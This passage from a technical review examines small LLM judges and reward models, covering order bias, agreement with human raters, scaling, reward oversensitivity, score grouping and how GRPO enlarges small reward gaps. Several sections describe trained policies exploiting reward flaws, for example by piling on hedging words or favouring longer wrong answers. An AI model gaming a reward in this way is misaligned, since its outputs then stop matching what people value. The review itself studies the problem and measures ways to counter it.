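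Size matters much less when the judge can see the correct answer. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, gave it to 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters. Across eight tests, Qwen3-4B judged 87.8 per cent of responses correctly and Qwen3-14B 89.5 per cent, each in the better of two settings. Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.4 per cent. Here again, a judge that accepts too many wrong responses can still have high accuracy if most responses are right. On one test of school mathematics, the two models that wrote the responses were right 95 and 82 per cent of the time, so a judge that accepted everything would have been about 89 per cent accurate. Even so, the narrow gap between the 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges suggests that missing knowledge explains much of the difference in JudgeBoard.

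Both responses in the egg pair are right, so comparing them with a correct answer can't show which is better. In SLMJury, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 did best at checking correctness but came ninth at rating the overall quality of conversations. Its quality ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models.

Having several copies of a small judge debate an answer sometimes helps. In JudgeBoard, Qwen3-8B rejected 13 per cent of wrong algebra answers without debate and 54 per cent with it, but Phi-4's rate fell from 34 to 29 per cent. Laddha and colleagues found that debate reduced accuracy in every configuration they tested. Their judges already had the correct answer, so debate may have had less to add.

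### Verdicts that change with the order

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of responses, on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, in which the error is hard to spot. GPT-4o answered difficult questions several times, and each pair combines one of its correct responses to a question with one of its wrong ones. Because the same model wrote both, their style does little to show which is correct.

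In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) had four small judges compare pairs of responses in both orders, using 534 pairs from JudgeBench and 1,802 from MT-Bench, an older set of chat questions. The table shows how often swapping the responses changed the judge's preference.

| Judge | JudgeBench | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% |
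| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% |

Repeating 100 of the pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, because the researchers had turned off random sampling. Swapping the order of the two responses changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. A judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict on about half the pairs, as Qwen3-1.7B did on JudgeBench. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters didn't reduce reversals on either set.

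*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured judges' overall lean towards one position on MT-Bench. The lean ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B, which gave about 69 per cent of its verdicts to one position. Small and low-cost models generally had the strongest lean. A judge that favours the first response in some pairs and the second in others may have no overall lean, so this measure can miss reversals.

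JudgeBench shows a judge each pair of responses in both orders. The judge gets credit only if it prefers the correct response both times, or prefers it once and calls a tie the other time, so choosing at random would score 25 per cent, not 50. With the same prompt, Llama-3.1 scored 40.9 per cent at 8 billion parameters, 52.3 at 70 billion and 56.9 at 405 billion. These models date from 2024, and OpenAI's o3-mini later reached 80.9 per cent by reasoning at length.

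Training a model to judge can partly offset its smaller size. Versions of the two smaller Llama models that Skywork trained as judges scored 53.4 and 57.4 per cent, which cut the gap between them from 11 points to 4. But training doesn't always work. PandaLM, a judge based on an older 7-billion-parameter Llama, scored 13.1 per cent, well below random guessing.

Tan and colleagues also tested a reward model that Skywork had built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It scored 62.3 per cent, 21 points more than the prompted version. Much of that gap comes from the scoring rule, because a reward model's verdict doesn't depend on the order of the responses, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. If the prompted judge's verdict changed with the order on 40 per cent of pairs, as it did in the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, counting those pairs as half right instead of wrong would raise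 its score from 40.9 to about 61 per cent, almost level with the reward model.

### Stable but wrong

Swapping the order of two responses can expose unreliable verdicts, but a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders can still be wrong. On the JudgeBench pairs where order made no difference, the four judges that Shaik and colleagues tested picked the correct response only 60 to 69 per cent of the time.

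Judges that repeat their scores exactly can still disagree with people. In September 2026, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reported an experiment with two judges small enough to run on a personal computer. A 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 answered each of 100 questions three times, with different amounts of randomness. Nine people rated each of the 300 responses from 0 to 100. The two judges, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then rated every response three times on the same scale, using a rubric that covered correctness, following instructions, completeness, clarity and any limits on how to write.

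The table shows how often each judge repeated its score exactly and how its average ratings compared with the people's.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average rating minus people's average | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Correlation with people, all responses | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.145–0.405 | 0.178–0.491 |
| Correlation, factual knowledge | 0.59 | 0.68 |
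| Correlation, following instructions | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Correlation, mathematics | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, reasoning | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Correlation, writing | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The low correlation is a more serious problem than the generous ratings, because it means the judges often ranked the responses differently from people. The people agreed closely with each other, so noise in their ratings can't explain the low correlation. The two judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with each other, higher than either had with people's ratings, so the judges probably share some mistakes that averaging their scores wouldn't remove.

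Both judges did best on factual questions. Each category has only 60 responses, so small differences between the lower correlations mean little, but the gap between the two judges in mathematics is probably too large to be due to chance. Response length doesn't explain the judges' disagreement with human raters, since adjusting for it lowered Llama's overall correlation by 0.010 and raised Qwen's by 0.024.

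The results may not carry over to better writing. GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, and half of its responses were 77 characters or shorter. Small judges might agree with people more about fluent responses, or they might agree less because the errors would be harder to see. The judges also rated responses one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would pick the better response in a close pair.

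### Knowledge improves with size, taste much less

Reward models allow a cleaner test of size, because researchers can train several from one family on the same pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, did this with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They used about 15 million pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange question sites, and treated the answer with more votes as the preferred one. As training went on, they measured the loss on other preference data:

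- Some tests contained well-written responses with factual errors, or responses that missed the point of the question. The loss fell steadily with more training data at all three sizes.
- Six tests contained right and wrong answers in programming, mathematics, science and following instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all six.
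- Other tests depended on taste, with labels from Arena users, NVIDIA's annotators or GPT-4. More data didn't reduce the loss at any size, and the two larger models did about equally well.

The researchers suspect that style partly explains the lack of progress on taste. Larger models relied less on length and formatting, which lowers their scores when the people or model supplying the labels prefer long, heavily formatted answers. After an adjustment for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels, but more training data still didn't help. Disagreement between raters may be another reason, since it limits how well any reward model can predict individual votes.

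Changes in accuracy during training also showed why a small model might favour longer answers. Very early in training, accuracy was 82 per cent on pairs where the preferred answer was longer and 57 per cent where it was shorter. The higher figure then stayed about the same while the lower one slowly rose. Preferring the longer answer is an easy rule that works for most pairs, and a model needs more data to learn the exceptions. With the same amount of data, smaller models relied more on length and formatting than larger ones.

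Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on existing preference datasets, without the forum votes. The table shows these models' accuracy in per cent, after an adjustment for style.

| Test | 7B, 7,000 pairs | 72B, 7,000 pairs | 7B, 800,000 pairs | 72B, 800,000 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena users' votes | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| Factual errors inserted into good answers | 78.3 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
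| Questions from many academic subjects | 63.6 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 70.7 | 72.8 | 76.6 | 87.8 |

A model ten times the size predicted Arena votes only about two points better. With the larger dataset, it was 11 points better on both academic questions and mathematics, a bigger lead than it had with 7,000 pairs. More labels therefore may not help a small reward model catch up, although the two datasets also differ in content. The differences on inserted errors are less certain, because that test has only 129 prompts.

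### Can better data make up for size?

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the best evidence that small reward models can compete with larger ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million carefully selected pairs. The table compares five of them with INF-ORM, an older 70-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers trained on different data. The Ties score reflects whether a reward model gives several correct answers similar scores and scores them higher than the wrong ones.

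| Reward model | Average of seven benchmarks | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9 | 90.3 | 54.8 | 34.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 75.2 | 93.0 | 59.7 | 48.7 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 77.8 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 79.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 85.8 | 97.0 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 73.8 | 92.1 | 54.0 | 86.2 |

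On average, the claim holds even for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, and it also holds on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. On Ties, however, the same model scores 37 points below INF-ORM. Skywork's Llama model is within five points of INF-ORM, a gap that could be due to chance with 102 prompts, but all four Qwen3 models are clearly worse. The small models can often tell right answers from wrong ones, but they are much less reliable at treating several good answers as equally good.

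Within the Qwen3 series, model size has almost no effect on scores for the easy pairs but adds 15 points on the hard ones. By the rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench, the effect of correctness rises from 1.3 in the smallest model to 1.8 in the largest, while the effect of style falls from 1.0 to 0.8. The smallest model therefore gives style almost as much weight as correctness.

Size helps more with some distinctions than with others. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, accuracy on factual errors in RewardBench 2 rises from 58 to 80 per cent, but accuracy on precise instructions rises only from 40 to 49. Skywork's scores on JudgeBench don't rise steadily with size, and are 67.6, 72.9, 69.5 and 73.4 per cent from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest.

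Much of Skywork's advantage over older models comes from its training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 of the selected pairs already had a higher average score than the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The whole series uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so the training loss doesn't explain the advantage.

The starting model matters as well. Skywork's two 8-billion-parameter models had the same training data, but the Llama model scored 16 points higher than the Qwen3 model on the hard pairs, a slightly larger gap than the one between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained nothing larger than 8 billion parameters because of the cost, so the comparison with INF-ORM doesn't show what a large model could learn from the same pairs. The WorldPM results suggest that a large model would again do better where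 the choice depends on knowledge.

### Checking a small judge

Anyone who uses a small LLM judge can test it on about 100 pairs of responses from their own task, showing it each pair in both orders. If the preferred response changes in 30 pairs, the true reversal rate is probably between about 20 and 40 per cent. Repeating some pairs in the same order shows how much of this inconsistency is random variation.

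The judge should finish writing before the user reads its verdict. Some evaluation software saves time by taking whichever verdict is most likely as the first token. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs for which small judges would not have started their answer with a verdict. Forcing a verdict from the first token produced reversals on 89.7 per cent of these pairs, compared with 47.5 per cent when the judges wrote their full answer. The shortcut mostly picked whichever response came first.

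To test whether the judge has the knowledge it needs, the user can take responses known to be good, change one fact in each, as in the wire pair, and count how often the judge prefers the original in both orders. Padding the wrong responses with harmless detail then shows whether length can outweigh the error. If the judge fails even without the padding, the user can add the correct answer to the prompt. If that works, a small judge may be good enough wherever correct answers are available. When the judge grades responses one at a time, the user should count the wrong answers it rejects separately from the right answers it accepts, because a judge that accepts everything can still have high overall accuracy.

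The user also needs some pairs that several people have judged equal, like the two dinner refusals. A judge that can declare ties should usually call these pairs ties. If it has to choose, the user can check whether it keeps picking the longer response or the one in the same position. With a reward model, the user can apply the same standard as Ties, which is that the score differences within these pairs should be smaller than the drop in score that an inserted error causes.

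## What happens when a language model is optimised against small reward differences?

A reward model can miss differences in quality between responses, and it can also give different scores to responses that are equally good. The second error rarely lowers its benchmark result, because one response is better than the other in most test pairs. It can do harm in reinforcement learning, because training makes higher-scoring responses more likely whether or not they are better.

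### Equal answers with unequal scores

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault *oversensitivity*. In its example, a user asks for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. The table shows the scores that an early Skywork reward model gave to seven possible answers.

| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
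| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won their title as partners, so both names are equally correct. But Strýcová scored 6.5 higher, which under the Bradley–Terry model would mean that raters favour her by about 665 to 1. Farah scored below Sock, even though only Farah won a title.

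Viswanathan and colleagues measure the two faults separately. Let $u$ be a response's true quality, $r$ its score and $\epsilon$ a tolerance, so that a difference in score of up to $\epsilon$ counts as a tie. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that the better of two responses scores higher by more than the tolerance. *Specificity* is the chance that two equally good responses score within the tolerance of each other:

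$$D(\epsilon) = P\bigl(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\bigr),$$

$$S(\epsilon) = P\bigl(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\bigr).$$

With a tolerance of 3, the Skywork model has a discriminative ability of 83.3 per cent on the full list of eight names, and a specificity of 25 per cent. Most benchmarks measure only discriminative ability, with a tolerance of zero. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 tests equally good answers, but it allows differences between their scores as long as the gap to the wrong answers is larger.

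### Why correct rankings aren't enough

Even a reward model that never ranks a pair wrongly can have low specificity. Suppose that quality comes in whole-number levels and that each level adds one unit to the score. Every score also contains an error, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The scores for neighbouring levels then never overlap, so a better response always scores higher. For a tolerance between 0 and 1, Viswanathan and colleagues show that

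$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad S(\epsilon) = \epsilon(2-\epsilon), \qquad \frac{D+S}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \epsilon - \frac{3}{4}\epsilon^2,$$

where $D$ applies to responses one level apart. With no tolerance, discriminative ability is 1 and specificity is 0, an average of one half. The average is highest at a tolerance of 2/3, where the two measures are 7/9 and 8/9 and their average is 5/6.

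If there are only two levels, a developer can do better by *discretising* the scores, which means setting every score above a threshold to 1 and every other score to 0. A threshold midway between the two levels gives a perfect 1 on both measures.

This comparison favours the threshold because it assumes correct placement, which requires knowing where one level ends and the next begins. If the threshold is a quarter of a unit too high, a quarter of the better responses get a 0. Discriminative ability then falls to 0.75, and specificity falls to about 0.81 if the equal pairs are split evenly between the two levels. Their average of 0.78 is worse than the average for the raw scores with the best tolerance. An error of about 0.18 units is enough to cancel the threshold's advantage.

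Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed errors, which make the scores for different levels overlap. An ideal threshold still has the higher average accuracy, but discretising now misses some real differences. If the levels are three standard deviations apart, the raw scores put 98 per cent of unequal pairs in the right order. The threshold separates only 87 per cent of them, and treats 88 per cent of equal pairs as equal.

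### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

Since nobody knows the levels in practice, Viswanathan and colleagues estimate which scores belong together:

1. They score each response four times, switching off a random 2 per cent of the network's internal signals each time. This is called *Monte Carlo dropout*, and the spread $\sigma$ of the four scores serves as an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty.
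2. For each pair of responses, they estimate the probability that the scores really lie within a distance $\Delta$ of each other. If the difference between the two scores is $\delta$ and $s = \sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, this is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - \delta}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - \delta}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

3. They form groups in which this probability is above a set minimum for every pair.
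4. They replace the scores with whole numbers, so that every response in the lowest group gets the same reward, every response in the next group gets one more, and so on.

For the Skywork models they set $\Delta$ to 10 and the minimum probability to 0.8. If each of the seven Wimbledon scores has a spread of 2, the method puts Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh in the upper group and everyone else in the lower one. Grouping can hide small errors in the scores, such as the false difference between Hsieh and her partner, but it can't correct large ones, so Cabal and Farah get the same reward as two people who didn't win.

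Dropout also may not reliably find false differences, because a reward model can be consistently wrong. A model that always scores longer answers higher may give each answer four nearly identical scores. Taking more than four scores didn't improve the results, so much of the benefit may come from the choice of $\Delta$. The researchers compared their method with averaging the dropout scores, clipping extreme scores and splitting the scores at the median, but not with grouping by distance alone.

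The next table shows their results on Ties as percentages. They scaled the scores for each prompt and used a tolerance of 0.10. The last two columns give the benchmark's usual score.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Grouped | Specificity, raw | Grouped | Usual score, raw | Grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 80.2 | 69.8 |
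| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 71.4 | 56.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 45.1 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 49.4 | 43.7 |

For every model, grouping raised the average of the two new measures by 1.5 to 11.4 points but lowered the usual score, largely because Ties doesn't allow a wrong answer to share a group with a correct one. The gain for Skywork V1 is uncertain because an appendix that varies the number of dropout scores gives a specificity of only 43.6 per cent with the usual four, barely above the raw model's.

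### Training on grouped scores

Viswanathan and colleagues then tested whether grouping produces better policies. They first built reward models with a known flaw. In most of the training pairs, the preferred response was the one that followed an instruction correctly, but in 10 or 20 per cent, both responses were equally correct and the preferred one used more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe".

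When 20 per cent of the pairs were flawed in this way, the policy trained on raw scores improved at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. Its answer to a riddle about a casino came to repeat the word "possibly" many times. The policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept most of its accuracy. Clipping extreme scores worked well when 10 per cent of the pairs were flawed but failed badly at 20 per cent.

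In a more realistic experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models, using a weak and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model. They tested the trained models on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems. The results below are the percentages of correct answers on MATH, the harder of the two mathematics sets. Before this training, the model scored 47.2%.

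| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Grouped | Strong penalty, raw | Grouped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Across all three tests, grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation, and the paper reports none that worsened by that much. But each result averages only three runs. With Skywork V2, the result fell from 51.6 to 33.4, which doesn't count as a loss because the three runs varied so much. In one of them, the policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the problem, a failure that also occurred with raw scores. On this test, grouping helped most with ArmoRM, whose raw scores had damaged the policy. The experiment gives little reason to use grouping with Skywork V2.

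### Does quality come in levels?

Viswanathan and colleagues defend the idea of levels by arguing that people can perceive only a limited number of differences. But that limit doesn't sort responses into levels. Suppose there are eleven answers to the egg question, each with a true score 0.2 higher than the one before. Raters would prefer the better of two neighbouring answers only 55 per cent of the time, but they would prefer the last answer to the first 88 per cent of the time, because those scores differ by 2. Any boundary between levels would have to separate two neighbouring answers that look almost equal to raters.

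Levels describe quality well when a response can only pass or fail, as with the Wimbledon question, a one-sentence limit or a calculation. Clarity and usefulness are more often a matter of degree. Half of the training prompts came from ordinary conversations, but all the tests of grouping, including Ties and the three tests of the trained policies, have clear right and wrong answers. They don't show how grouping affects the quality of explanations or advice.

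### How GRPO enlarges small gaps

The training runs in these experiments used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses. The algorithm compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) writes the result, called the *advantage*, as

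$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \varepsilon}.$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Suppose four responses to one prompt receive rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Their average is 0.515 and their standard deviation is about 0.0112. Four responses to another prompt receive 1, 2, 3 and 4, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. If the constant $\varepsilon$ is negligible, both groups have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so GRPO treats differences of 0.01 the same as differences of 1. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would roughly halve the advantages in the first group and hardly change those in the second.

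*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The response with the higher reward gets 1 and the other gets −1, however close their rewards are.

The correct Schrödinger's cat answer scored 4.48, the one with a wrong word 4.47 and the longer wrong one 4.66. In a group of three, their advantages would be −0.65, −0.76 and 1.41, so training would strongly favour the longer wrong answer and discourage the other two almost equally.

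Dividing by the standard deviation does have a purpose. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), it keeps the size of updates similar across prompts and makes training more stable. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much of the variation in rewards is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus random noise, so that

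$$\sigma_r^2 \approx \operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise}).$$

Suppose the noise in the rewards always has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true quality of responses to one prompt has a standard deviation of 1, noise makes up about 1 per cent of the variance in their rewards. If the standard deviation of true quality is 0.05 for another prompt, noise makes up 80 per cent. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives both prompts equal influence, whereas updates for the second would otherwise be about a ninth as large. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum noise in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

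The same 2025 study tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward model's scores. Leaving out the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7 to 52.6 per cent, and the win rate on creative writing from 61.1 to 68.1 per cent. It made little difference on mathematics, where an automatic check gave rewards of only 0 or 1. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found only small differences between versions of GRPO for a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics.

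Leaving out the division can harm training. *GDPO* (2026) describes training small models to call software tools, with separate rewards for the right call and the right format. With the standard algorithm, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format 76 per cent of the time. Without the division, it never used the right format, although its accuracy was nearly the same. As a compromise, *STAR-GRPO* (2026) proposes assessing each response twice and shrinking the update when the two assessments give the reward little support.

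Random noise and a consistent bias also affect the policy differently. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a grader that wrongly passes a share $\delta_{FP}$ of bad answers and wrongly fails a share $\delta_{FN}$ of good ones. The policy still improves, but more slowly, if $1 - \delta_{FP} - \delta_{FN}$ is positive, and it gets worse if this number is negative. A consistent preference for length does more than slow learning, because length may determine all of the advantages in a group of equally good responses.

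### When the scores barely differ

Removing differences between scores can also go too far. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that learning is slow if a reward model gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write. Let $V$ be the variance of the rewards among the policy's own responses, averaged over prompts. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower limit proportional to

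$$V^{-1/3}.$$

Dividing the variance by a thousand therefore raises this limit tenfold. An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

The paper's main experiment used ArmoRM's scores as the true measure of quality and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several imperfect reward models. Another reward model ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but with much smaller differences between scores. Training with it raised the true reward considerably more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's responses correctly.

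After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations seem to come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but to give rewards that varied little, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

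Variation in a reward model's scores isn't enough by itself either. When Razin and colleagues tested public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the fastest rise in its own scores, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate. In longer training, less accurate reward models also tended to stop raising the true reward sooner, and the true reward could fall.

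These results are harder to interpret because ArmoRM was the standard, and it had the lowest specificity of the four reward models that Viswanathan and colleagues tested. Some of the measured improvement may have been closer agreement with ArmoRM in cases where it found a difference that didn't exist.

The effect of small differences also depends on the algorithm. The main experiment used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so if a reward model shrinks all its differences by the same factor, the advantages stay the same, as they did for the two groups of four responses. If all the rewards in a group are exactly equal, however, every advantage is zero. *PAPO* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model learned from right-or-wrong rewards, the share of responses with zero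 advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent during training, and accuracy levelled off at the same time.

Grouping scores can cause the same loss of information. Equal rewards are right for the two dinner refusals, from which the policy should learn nothing, but they discard a small but real improvement between the two egg answers.

### Telling excellent responses from good ones

As a policy improves, more of its responses are good, and the reward model has to distinguish between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the highest-scoring responses do the most damage. Their argument starts from the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$:

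$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. The exponential multiplies the probability of high-scoring responses far more than that of others.

Suppose reward and true quality are each measured from 0 to 1 by a response's rank among the starting policy's responses, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The trained policy then draws 63 per cent of its responses from the top tenth by reward and less than 1 per cent from the bottom half. If the rewards are correct, its average response is better than 90 per cent of the starting policy's. Reversing the order of rewards within the bottom half leaves this figure at about 90 per cent, while reversing it within the top half lowers the figure to about 60 per cent.

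Giving the best responses the same score is less harmful than reversing their order. If a reward model scores the whole top tenth equally, unlimited optimisation can still reach an average rank of 95 per cent instead of 100. So the theory gives a strong reason to keep mediocre responses from scoring highest, and a weaker one to rank the best against each other. However, rank doesn't measure how much better one response is than another, and for a medical question, small differences in rank near the top could matter a great deal.

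Zhang and colleagues use rubrics to find these differences. GPT-4.1 first writes a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a response's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The researchers then score a pool of responses from strong models and give GPT-4.1 the best two. It identifies how they differ and adds or refines criteria, and the process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical example, two very good answers had the same score until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

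They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the resulting rewards. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The "good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last row uses several strong models.

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | General prompts | Medicine | Finance |
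| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| With one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| With one pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| With four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| With four pairs of great, varied responses | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Policies trained with the first two kinds of rubric, or with a single great pair, also peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics kept their gains for longer. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect its own biases. On a medical benchmark with criteria from experts, which is a better check, the score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

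The refined rubrics still left many good responses tied. On pairs of stronger responses, they matched GPT-4.1's preference 48 or 49 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent for the original rubrics. The researchers counted every tie as an error, so these figures aren't worse than chance. Some ties may have been correct, since GPT-4.1 had to pick a winner even when two responses were equally good. Like RightDiff, the method may also separate two equally good responses by a difference that doesn't matter, and the model would then be rewarded for that difference.

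### Finding out what the variation tracks

These findings are consistent if variation in rewards helps when it follows quality and harms otherwise, as Viswanathan and colleagues suggest. Razin and colleagues' flat reward model gave similar rewards to responses that differed in quality by their standard. Hedging added reward differences unrelated to the task. A rubric also gives discrete rewards, so Zhang and colleagues' refinements add levels where they expect a real difference, while grouping removes levels where the difference is probably false.

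A developer can find out which problem is present by sampling responses from the policy itself, for example eight for each of 400 prompts. A benchmark of other models' responses can be misleading. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models correctly ranked 76 per cent of pairs from an existing dataset but only 59 per cent of pairs from the policy.

The simplest check is to measure the share of prompts whose responses differ in reward, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines. If the share is low, the reward is too coarse or the prompts are too easy or too hard. If it is high, the developer can reword some responses without changing their content and score them again. Suppose the scores of reworded versions of the same response have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scores of different responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.12. Wording then accounts for about 70 per cent of the variance,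 and dividing reward differences by the standard deviation would mostly enlarge noise.

Rewording can't reveal a bias that affects every version, so the developer also needs human judgments. Raters could compare the two highest-scoring responses to each prompt without seeing the scores. One vote on each of 400 pairs is enough to distinguish a 55 per cent preference from an even split. If the response with the higher reward wins no more than half the votes, the reward differences at the top don't reflect what raters value. If it wins mainly when it is longer or more heavily formatted, style may explain the result. Comparing pairs of similar length would test this.

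An even split doesn't show that the responses are equally good, because the reward model may be missing differences raters can see. Having several raters judge the same 50 or so pairs would help to tell which is the case. If they agree with each other but not with the rewards, the reward model needs better labels or more specific criteria. If they also disagree with each other, the developer can group the scores or stop dividing by the standard deviation, then check that the policy still learns. The comparisons are worth repeating during training, because a policy that has learned to exploit a small bias will write different responses from those the raters first saw.
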